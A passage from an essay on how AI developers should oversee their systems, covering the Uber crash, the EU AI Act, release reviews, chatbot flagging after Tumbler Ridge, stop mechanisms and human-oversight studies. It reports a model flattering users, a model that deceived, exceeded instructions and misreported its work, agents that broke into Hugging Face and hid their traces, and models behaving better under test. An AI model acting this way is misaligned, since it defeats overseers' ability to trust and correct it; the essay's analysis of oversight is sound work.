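
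The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Taken individually, most of Uber's decisions had a plausible reason, such as reducing false alarms, avoiding radar interference, or putting more cars on the road. Together, they left one person as almost the only protection against a fault that the company should have expected.

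### The moral crumple zone

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, NHPR reported.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish had already coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this position. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, though she had little control over its behaviour. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it.

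Vasquez fits the description only in part, because she could have stopped the car. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond. Vasquez was also watching television at the wheel, which would be wrong in any car. An operator who was watching the road and had only the 0.2 seconds between the alert and the impact would fit the description better.

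But Uber had good reason to foresee Vasquez's fault. People are very poor at watching for rare failures in an automated system, as the NTSB concluded from decades of research. In less than a year before the crash, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It filmed all of them but seldom checked the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed hers. Vasquez's guilt does not excuse Uber's failure. The injustice Elish describes is that the criminal case dealt with only one of those who contributed to the crash.

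The changes Uber made afterwards support the third premise, because Vasquez could not have made any of them. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to settle which system's braking commands took priority, so the Volvo's protections stayed on. It had also removed the one-second delay, put a second person back in the car, and installed a camera that raised an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds.

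Governments did little to oversee safety either. Arizona's transport department, its public safety department and the state's committee on self-driving cars had collected no safety information from the companies testing there, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. At the federal level, companies could choose whether to submit a safety assessment, and nobody published an evaluation of those submitted. By late 2019 only 16 companies had submitted one, although 62 held permits to test in California alone.

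This counts against the view that developers should leave safeguards to democratic governments. Arizona's elected government made its choice without knowing about the disabled brakes or the unwatched cameras. A regulator can set a standard for the whole industry and punish those who break it, which no developer can do, but the regulator still depends on developers to disclose how their systems work.

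### How the EU's AI Act divides the work

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight of a high-risk system between its provider and its deployer, the organisation that uses it. The provider is roughly the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, override or reverse its output, and halt it safely. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite grounds for doubt. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to put in place.

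Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider.

Cars fall mainly under separate European rules, but the same division of duties would have suited the Tempe case. As both developer and deployer, Uber would have been responsible for the missing alert, which was a design failure, and for the unwatched cameras, which were a supervision failure. In the housing office, the provider would have to supply a way to put a refusal on hold, and the office would have to appoint an official who understands the refusals and has the authority to reverse them.

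This division leaves a gap when a product has several makers. If a software firm builds the housing agent on another company's general-purpose model and sells it under its own name, the firm is the provider. A different part of the Act requires the model's developer to give the firm technical documentation, but Article 14 does not bind the developer directly. The firm may be unable to make the agent stop cleanly or report its actions accurately if the underlying model does neither reliably. The moral duty applies to the model's developer even where this legal duty does not, because only the developer can change some of what the model does.

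Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment dated 8 July, postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, lists human oversight and automatic logging among the postponed obligations.

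Under the amended *Article 113*, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery. Until the requirements apply, a European tenant whose city uses such an agent has to rely on other laws and on the companies involved choosing to act responsibly.

### Models that the developer cannot take back

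Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with suitable computers can then download the model, run it privately and modify it. The developer cannot see how they use it, and cannot fix or shut down their copies. People can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, often at modest cost.

The toolmaker's objection is strongest here, because someone else now controls the model. If nobody can be obliged to do the impossible, the developer has no duty to supervise copies it cannot reach. Someone who removes a model's safeguards and uses it to break into a hospital's computers bears heavy responsibility for the result.

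Open weights also give deployers some of the powers that, under the third premise, only developers have. A housing office that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can examine the model, keep complete records and refuse an update it has not tested. Outside researchers can look for faults without the developer's permission. For review in particular, an open model may serve the public better than a closed one whose developer discloses little.

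A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of the model, but it makes that choice while it still has a duty of precaution. Because it cannot withdraw the model later to correct a mistake, it needs stronger evidence of safety before release than a company that can, much as Wiener advised for machines that nobody can interrupt. It should test the model with the safeguards trained away, because some people who download it will remove them. If that version could help someone cause mass death, and the help is not already easy to get elsewhere, the developer should keep the weights private. For a small model that summarises letters, the same tests would be brief and publication easy to justify.

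Some duties continue after a developer publishes a model. The developer can supply logging tools and clear instructions with the model, accept reports of faults, warn the public about serious ones and correct them in the next version. The AI Act similarly excuses open-source general-purpose models from some of its documentation requirements, unless the models are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk.

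## What developers have to build and how they must use it

A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can still monitor, correct and withdraw it, so its engineers need to know what to build.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses hospital examples to show that one system may need several overseers. A radiologist corrects an error in an AI system's report on one patient. A designer notices that the system is getting worse over many cases, and retrains it. The radiologist could do her job perfectly for years without seeing that trend. A compliance officer uses patients' reports to order retraining.

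The table sets out five mechanisms that a developer needs.

| Mechanism | What goes in | Who decides | What can follow | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review before release | Test results and testers' doubts | Someone who does not gain from an early launch | Release, limited release, more work or cancellation | Good scores outweigh a fault that no test measured |
| Limits and escalation during use | Flagged conversations or actions, with their context | A trained reviewer, then a specialist | Dismissal, a ban or a warning to someone outside | Reviewers have too much to read, or find a danger and tell nobody |
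| Stopping | An alarm or a report from staff | Anyone on duty | A pause, loss of access or a return to an earlier version | Other copies and half-finished tasks carry on |
| Records | Version, instructions, files read, actions and approvals | The developer, under rules that outsiders can inspect | Explanation, appeal and correction | The system writes its own record and gets it wrong |
| Investigation | Records, interviews and similar past cases | People independent of those who ran the system | Repairs, repayment, new rules and a public report | The company investigates itself and chooses what to publish |

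### Review before release

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, went through OpenAI's usual checks, but the company had to start withdrawing it four days after the rollout began because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the failure.

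OpenAI had run automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour. Experienced staff had talked to it at length, in what they called "vibe checks". Safety tests, which mostly concerned harm by malicious users, could block the launch. A small number of users then tried the new version, and the company looked at how they used and rated it.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good and trial users liked the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

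The numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed, because people tend to like flattery and a flattering model will do well in a trial that measures whether users like it. The training had a similar weakness, because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This change and others had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

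A tester's unease is a good reason to hold a release for a few days while someone finds out what the tester noticed. It cannot be a permanent veto, or hardly any model would be released. A delay would have done little harm in this case, because users already had a working version. OpenAI has since promised to treat faults such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the trial results look good. But the company still makes that decision, and it profits from launching. The promise would be stronger if somebody with no stake in the launch date could impose a hold, and anyone who lifted it had to give written reasons.

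Developers should also set the standard before they see the results, since it is easy to find excuses for a disappointing score. OpenAI does this in two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its obligations under laws such as the EU's AI Act, says that the separate *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. An outsider checking whether a model met the standard must therefore first find out which standard applied.

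In September 2026, a failed review stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what people had asked without checking back. It could also misreport what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). At the time of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had used its deception tests mainly to track progress and seldom to block a launch.

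Anthropic had made a different choice in April 2026, when it restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Those organisations could use it to secure their software. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

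Restricting GPT-6.1 Astra to honest customers would not have solved much, because even they could not rely on it. Mythos Preview was useful to responsible users and dangerous mainly if malicious ones got access, so a limited release was reasonable. But a limited release also lets a private company decide whose computers become safer first, and the company owes everyone else an explanation of how it chose. Both kinds of review become less reliable if a model detects signs of a test, because it may then behave better than it would in ordinary use.

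Checks just before release also come too late for some systems, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in internal testing. After that break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring, and it did not restart one large training run until 28 August. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI also announced that month that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in its upcoming Astra model, and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements. OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra that tests whether the model acts as people intend and could block even the company's own staff from using it. All developers of agents with critical hacking abilities should have a check before their staff use them.

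### Limits and escalation during use

Testers can only try the situations they think of, so once people are using a model, its developer needs rules about what to block automatically, what to send to a human reviewer and what that reviewer may do. For an agent, people can write many of these rules before it starts work, as the head of the research group did. The developer of a chatbot has to find a few dangerous conversations among an enormous number of harmless ones.

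Suppose people have 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot, and an automatic filter flags one in 10,000 for human review. If a reviewer can handle 100 of these 10,000 flagged conversations in an eight-hour day, with less than five minutes for each, the developer needs 100 reviewers on duty every day. It must employ 140 if each works five days a week.

Suppose also that 200 of the day's conversations contain real signs of planned violence. The developer can adjust the filter's sensitivity, and these hypothetical figures show the results.

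| Share flagged | Flagged a day | Reviewers on duty | Dangerous conversations flagged | Dangerous conversations missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 80 | 120 | 920 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 140 | 60 | 9,860 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 180 | 20 | 99,820 |

Moving the setting from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 finds 60 more dangerous conversations, and reviewers must read 150 more conversations for each one found. Moving it again to one in 1,000 finds only 40 more, and reviewers must read 2,250 for each. Someone who has three harmless conversations a day would have about one a year read by a stranger at the most sensitive setting, compared with about one every nine years at the middle setting. Crime novelists and people in distress would have their conversations read more often, because they write about violence more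 than others do.

A developer should decide how many missed cases and how much intrusion it can justify, then hire reviewers accordingly or improve the filter. Under pressure, it may instead set the filter to suit the number of reviewers it already employs. To choose a justifiable setting, it has to estimate how many cases the filter misses, which is difficult. At the middle setting, reviewers would need to read about 1.7 million randomly chosen unflagged conversations to find one dangerous case. Feeding the filter realistic made-up conversations and counting how many it catches is cheaper and much less intrusive.

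OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a review process in which automated systems flag an account or conversation and trained reviewers read it in context, because a message that looks harmless alone may be worrying as part of a longer pattern. The reviewers can dismiss the case, refer it for deeper investigation, or ban the user, who may appeal. If the company finds an imminent and credible risk to others, it tells the police.

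### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, that process led OpenAI to ban the ChatGPT account of a person who later committed one of the worst mass shootings in Canadian history. An automated system detected the account, and people at the company reviewed it. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's minister for AI that they did not tell the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". The attacker opened a second account, which the company discovered only after her name became public.

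On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that about two dozen other people were injured.

How OpenAI reached its decision is in dispute. Fortune (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities. Victims and their families, who have sued the company, allege that its investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the Canadian police. They say the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators to protect OpenAI's image. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team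 was involved in the decision, and denied that public relations played any part, Bond reported. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) reports the same allegation and denial.

If the allegation is true, OpenAI let people responsible for its reputation decide a question of public safety. But the process was faulty even in the company's own version of events. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under its newer rules, so by its current standard, the rule reviewers applied in June 2025 was too strict about referrals.

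Under those newer rules, a person may count as dangerous even if they have not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised to give the Canadian police a direct contact and to get better at detecting banned users who return. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

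British Columbia itself sued OpenAI in September (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuit From British Columbia Over Tumbler Ridge Shooting*). Its attorney general has also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*).

Nobody can know whether calling the police would have prevented the attack, but the ban did not. It enforced the company's terms of use without reducing the danger to the town, and it did not even keep the attacker off ChatGPT.

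### Whether finding a danger creates a duty to act

Suppose a hotel cleaner finds a rifle in a guest's room, beside a plan of the local school with the exits marked. She did nothing to create the danger, but she ought to report it, because she may be the only person who knows about it and a phone call takes little effort. A developer is in a similar position when its reviewer reads a credible plan for an attack. It is also more closely connected to the danger than the cleaner is, because the user is having the conversation with its own product.

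OpenAI has argued in court that it had no such duty. In September it filed dozens of motions to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). In December it argued that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch story.

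The therapist's duty comes largely from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and the student killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who finds, or should have found, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

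OpenAI is right that its position differs from a therapist's. A therapist has professional training and knows her patient, while a developer sees text from hundreds of millions of people and may not be able to tell a threat from a short story. This is a good reason not to require a warning whenever a filter flags something, but a weaker one once trained staff have read the conversation in context and judged the user dangerous enough to ban. Even if the court agrees with OpenAI about the law, the company may still have a moral obligation to warn. It already tells the police about imminent and credible risks, which is hard to explain unless it thinks it should.

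OpenAI also defended its model's conduct, saying that ChatGPT refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, Bot Mutiny reported. Those replies may have been right, but so many refusals to one person are also a warning sign that a review process should flag.

A duty to act on findings could encourage developers not to look for them. A company that doesn't read flagged conversations won't learn of any harmful plans in them, and so won't have to report them. Lange's obligation to know rules this out, at least morally, because it requires developers that could detect serious harm to look for it. But if courts or legislatures punished companies only for ignoring what they found, companies would still benefit from not looking.

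The duty to act does not always require calling the police. A reviewer could ask a specialist for a second opinion, or keep an account under observation instead of banning it. OpenAI has planned a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact for the company to notify. The duty is to choose a response likely to reduce the danger, and to record why. A ban alone seldom meets that standard when the danger lies outside the chatbot.

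### Privacy and the cost of false reports

The main objection to reporting users to the police is that people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else. A user who writes about a violent fantasy has usually done nothing wrong, and may be trying to understand it or get rid of it. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) argues that governments should respond to Tumbler Ridge by demanding more openness from AI companies, not more reports to the police.

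William Clark, a dissenting judge in *Tarasoff*, feared that the duty to warn would make everyone less safe, because patients who expected their therapists to report them would stop talking or never seek treatment. Chatbot users could react the same way, or move to an open-weight model on their own computer, which won't suggest a crisis line unless someone has trained it to.

False reports do harm too. Armed police may arrive at the home of someone who is frightened or delusional. In a country that persecutes dissidents, a report of "threats" could put a protester in prison, so a developer cannot use a rule designed for Canada in every country.

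Another invented calculation shows how much the value of a report depends on accuracy. Suppose one in every 1,000 people a developer reports would otherwise kill eight others, and the police prevent half of these attacks. Every 1,000 reports then save four lives on average. At $10 million per life, each report is worth $40,000, which would justify a good deal of police time and distress to innocent people. If only one in a million of those reported would attack, each report is worth $40, which is too little to justify police involvement.

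A developer can't tell which case is closer to its own unless it learns what happened after its reports. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page shows 126,597 reports about child exploitation for the first half of 2026. Comparable figures on planned violence, including how many reports the police considered unfounded, would let outsiders judge whether the threshold is sensible.

Openness of this kind cannot replace reporting, since published statistics would not have warned anyone in Tumbler Ridge. Privacy is a strong reason to limit how many conversations people read, who reads them and how long the company keeps them. It is a much weaker reason to stay silent after a trained reviewer has found a credible plan to kill, because that conversation is no longer private and other people's lives are at stake.

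### A dependable way to stop the system

OpenAI stopped the GPT-4o update in two steps. Late on the Sunday after the rollout, it quickly reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. A developer therefore needs both a quick way to limit the damage and an earlier version it can safely return to.

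Agents are harder to stop because the effects of their actions continue after they stop. If an official halts the housing agent after it sends a payment but before it records the payment, her office may pay the tenant twice. The developer should divide the work into steps that the agent can either finish or undo, and show the official where the agent stopped.

A stop must reach every agent and any programs the agents have left running on other machines. When hundreds of agents are at work, as in the Hugging Face break-in, stopping one leaves the others running. The stop must also work from outside the model, by cancelling its passwords and cutting off its network access and computing power. Otherwise it depends on the model's cooperation.

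A working stop switch is of little use if employees are afraid to press it. An employee may expect trouble from her manager if she halts a profitable system over a false alarm, so she may wait and hope that the problem goes away. Developers can correct this by letting anyone on duty stop the system and requiring a senior person's approval to restart it. They should also practise stopping it, since a procedure that nobody has tried may fail in an emergency. The deployer needs people who can take over the work where a sudden stop would be dangerous, as with the agent that dispatches ambulances.

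### Records that permit reconstruction

For an inspector to explain why the tenant was refused, the record should show not only how the agent read her pay slip but also which version of the agent handled her application, what instructions it had, which documents it opened and whether anyone approved the result. The version matters because developers often change their models. OpenAI, for example, released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year. If the developer has kept the old version, the inspector can rerun the application without the bonus and see whether the tenant is still refused.

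Having separate software record each of an agent's actions as it happens is more reliable than depending on the agent's own description, which is not a sufficient record. GPT-6.1 Astra failed its review partly because it misreported what it had done. The income database, for example, can log what the agent requested and received. The developer should store these logs where the agent cannot alter them, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide what they had done.

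Good records also create a privacy risk, because the housing office would hold a detailed file on every applicant's finances that thieves would want to steal and other government departments might want to read. The office could keep the few facts that determined each decision for as long as the applicant can appeal, delete the rest sooner, and log the name of everyone who opens a file.

### Investigation after an incident

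Someone then has to use the records to find out what went wrong. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is a fairly good example of how to do this. The company gives a timeline, names the checks that failed, explains why they failed and admits an error of judgment. The programmer Simon Willison had criticised the company's initial statement as thin, but in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) he compared the longer one to a good report on a computer outage.

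Even so, OpenAI investigated itself and decided what to publish. Tim Marple, who worked on its investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are those who profit from them. After the Tempe crash, by contrast, the NTSB could examine the car's data and publish conclusions that embarrassed Uber. Lawsuits can reveal some of the same information, but slowly. Bot Mutiny reports that it took until December 2026 for a judge to refuse OpenAI's request to keep all of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations sealed.

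O'Leary wrote in February that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", but the company did not answer when Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect. It is still unclear whether that was before the attack. If it was, OpenAI already had a rule under which it would have reported the account it banned in June, and could have applied that rule to its old cases in time to warn the police.

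A developer that discovers its rule for reporting people was too strict should apply the new rule to the past cases it still holds in which it decided not to report someone. Privacy limits how far back it can look, since it cannot re-examine conversations it has rightly deleted. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that Canada's AI minister said, after speaking to Altman, that OpenAI would re-examine cases it had flagged in the past, but the company did not specifically confirm this.

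## How well human oversight works

The argument's fourth premise, that oversight and review reduce harm, depends largely on what people notice and whether they act on it. Reviewing old cases, for example, helps only if the reviewer notices something that was missed the first time. Researchers have mostly tested how well people notice and act on problems during live oversight, in which someone checks a system's output while there is still time to change it.

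### What an effective overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and set out four conditions a person must meet to reduce it.

A human overseer needs causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button gives her only a "pseudo-option", and so does an office that routinely ignores her objections. She also needs epistemic access, enough knowledge to recognise a risk and choose a response, though she need not know everything. She needs self-control to settle on an action and carry it out. An exhausted person lacks it, and so does anyone whose job is too dull for any normal person to concentrate on. Finally, she needs fitting intentions. A racist who overrules an admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly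 may meet the other three conditions, but he makes the results worse.

The first three are also roughly the conditions for moral responsibility, so an organisation that denies a supervisor any one of them cannot properly blame her for the results.

Gaube and colleagues turn these conditions into questions a designer can answer. For monitoring, they ask whether the right information is available and whether the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. For intervention, they ask whether she is able to act and whether the action is feasible at that moment. One of their examples is a hiring manager who uses an AI system that scores recorded job interviews. The system first transcribes each answer, and it makes more mistakes when the sound is poor, especially if the applicant's first language is not English, so a good applicant can get a low score. The table applies both frameworks to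 the hiring manager, and the failures in its last column are invented.

| Condition | What the designer should ask | What the hiring manager needs | How she might lack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Is the intervention feasible? | Authority to ignore a score, and time to watch the interview | She has 300 applicants and one afternoon |
| Epistemic access | Is the information available, noticed and understood? | A warning that a transcript is unreliable | She sees only the score |
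| Self-control | Can she act on her judgment? | A workload that lets her concentrate | She is reading her two-hundredth score of the day |
| Fitting intentions | Is she willing to act? | A wish to treat applicants fairly | Her bonus depends on filling posts quickly |

The developer has to supply the warning, but the employer controls the reviewer's workload and bonus. If she must write a report when she overrules a score but not when she accepts one, she has a reason to accept scores she doubts.

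### People and AI on the same task

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and each measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI system did it alone, and how well they did it together. To compare very different tasks, the researchers expressed differences in performance in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores usually vary. On this scale, 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

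"When combinations of humans and AI are useful," a 2024 meta-analysis, found that people working with AI performed better than people alone, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

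One research team found that people and AI working together did worse than the AI alone on one task and better than either alone on another, using the same interface. The AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, people scored 55 per cent, and together they reached 69 per cent. At classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

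Those experiments mostly used older systems that classify or predict. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an analysis of generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, covering 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 below the better of the two working alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and humans checked only small samples, so the data may contain some errors. Still, the same pattern appeared with newer technology and an almost completely new set of studies. The combination did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this result is exploratory.

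In most of these experiments, a person did a task with advice, and average performance on such a task is not the same as safety. An overseer may instead be there to prevent a rare disaster, and preventing one could justify many small mistakes. But the results show that a human check can add errors as well as remove them.

Suppose the official in the housing office checks 1,000 refusals. She corrects 40 per cent of the wrong ones but also reverses 4 per cent of the correct ones.

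| | Agent wrong in 50 refusals | Agent wrong in 10 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals she corrects | 20 | 4 |
| Correct refusals she reverses | 38 | about 40 |
| Total errors after her check | 68 | about 46 |

Her check increases the number of errors in both cases, and it does more damage with the better agent. But some errors are worse than others. If a wrongful refusal does three times as much harm as a mistaken payment, her check is worthwhile with the first agent, because correcting 20 wrongful refusals prevents as much harm as 60 mistaken payments would cause, and she makes only 38. It is not worthwhile with the second agent, because her four corrections are equivalent to only 12 mistaken payments, fewer than she makes. A developer could improve the results by sending her only the doubtful refusals, which would give her fewer chances to reverse a correct one.

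### Whether professionals correct a biased system

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni et al., 2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers in a timed task and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

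About a third of the participants chose without help. Another third received advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received advice from a "generic" system that took both into account and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the system's advice might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. Those without advice favoured women and Germans. Those advised by the fair system still favoured Germans but not women, and those advised by the generic system discriminated against women and Italians.

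The participants often rejected the AI's advice, even when it clearly favoured one applicant, and they tended to overrule the fair system in favour of the kind of applicant they already preferred. They had full power over the choice and knew about the bias, so the weak points were their intentions and their instructions. In later interviews, 13 participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to overrule the AI.

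The models were simple statistical ones and the stakes were a few euros, so the exact effects may not carry over to a bank that uses a current system. But the difficulty of detecting bias in a single decision will. Any particular woman might have been the weaker candidate, so the bias appeared only across many choices. Somebody therefore has to examine the overall results, including overseers' corrections. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the Commission's EU Policy Lab, also calls for oversight of the whole system instead of reliance on individuals.

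### Automation bias

People can also trust a machine too much. In a 1992 aviation study, pilots in a simulator faced an engine fire and an automated checklist that recommended shutting down the wrong engine. Three quarters of them did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Only a quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) recount this study in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* and distinguish two forms of the bias. In the weak form, the pilot never looks at the instrument that contradicts the machine, which they regard as a kind of negligence. In the strong form, he sees the instrument and follows the machine anyway, which they regard as a surrender of judgment that he had a duty to exercise.

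The two forms need different remedies. Moving the contrary evidence to the middle of the screen helps a pilot who hasn't looked at it, but not one who has looked and still trusts the computer more. The second pilot may need to see the computer fail. Sterz and colleagues recommend training that shows overseers faulty outputs before they start work.

Jovchevski and colleagues don't count every mistaken approval as bias. If an employer gives a reviewer only a few seconds for each decision, she has no real chance to check it, and whoever set the pace is at fault. Some people make the opposite mistake and reject a machine's good advice after seeing it make one error.

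Automation bias is hard to eliminate because trusting a reliable machine is usually sensible. An overseer who has seen 5,000 correct results has good reason to turn her attention elsewhere, and she will probably miss the next error. Automation bias is also hard to prove. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that a court can say an overseer was biased only if it knows what an unbiased one would have decided. People often disagree about that on questions of fairness.

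### Loss of skill

The more work a system does, the less practice its overseers get. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts. She may gradually lose the ability to notice missing clauses, because she learned to do that by drafting contracts herself.

Some evidence comes from a study of experienced doctors in Poland who had started to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies (Budzyń et al., 2025). In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the tool was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the decline. It also concerned an image-recognition tool, and nobody yet knows how quickly people lose the skills they need to oversee AI agents.

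Airlines deal with this problem by having pilots fly regularly without the autopilot. A housing office could similarly have its officials decide some applications from scratch each week, which would keep them in practice and let the office compare their decisions with the agent's. But the exercise uses up some of the time that the office bought the agent to save, and managers will be tempted to cancel it.

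### Approving an agent's actions

In the older experiments, the pilots and the bankers received one recommendation at a time. An agent may take hundreds of actions in a row, so the error rates from those experiments cannot be assumed to apply to agents, although the limits of human attention probably do. Much of the evidence on current agents comes from Anthropic, whose agent Claude Code writes and runs software. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file.

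Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of the requests were presumably harmless and a careful person would have approved them too, so the high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. A better test is how people respond to a dangerous request.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a test of human oversight. The company hired 1,053 people to do coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. The testers knew that Anthropic was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Only 143 of them (13.6 per cent) refused the command. An automatic reviewer, a second AI model that checks the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

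The reviewer blocked 937 commands, including 800 that the testers approved, so both blocked 137. The testers blocked six that the reviewer missed, so using both checks would have stopped 943. The fourth premise concerns the harm that other safeguards fail to prevent, so the relevant figure is the share of the reviewer's 116 missed commands that the testers caught, which was about one in 20.

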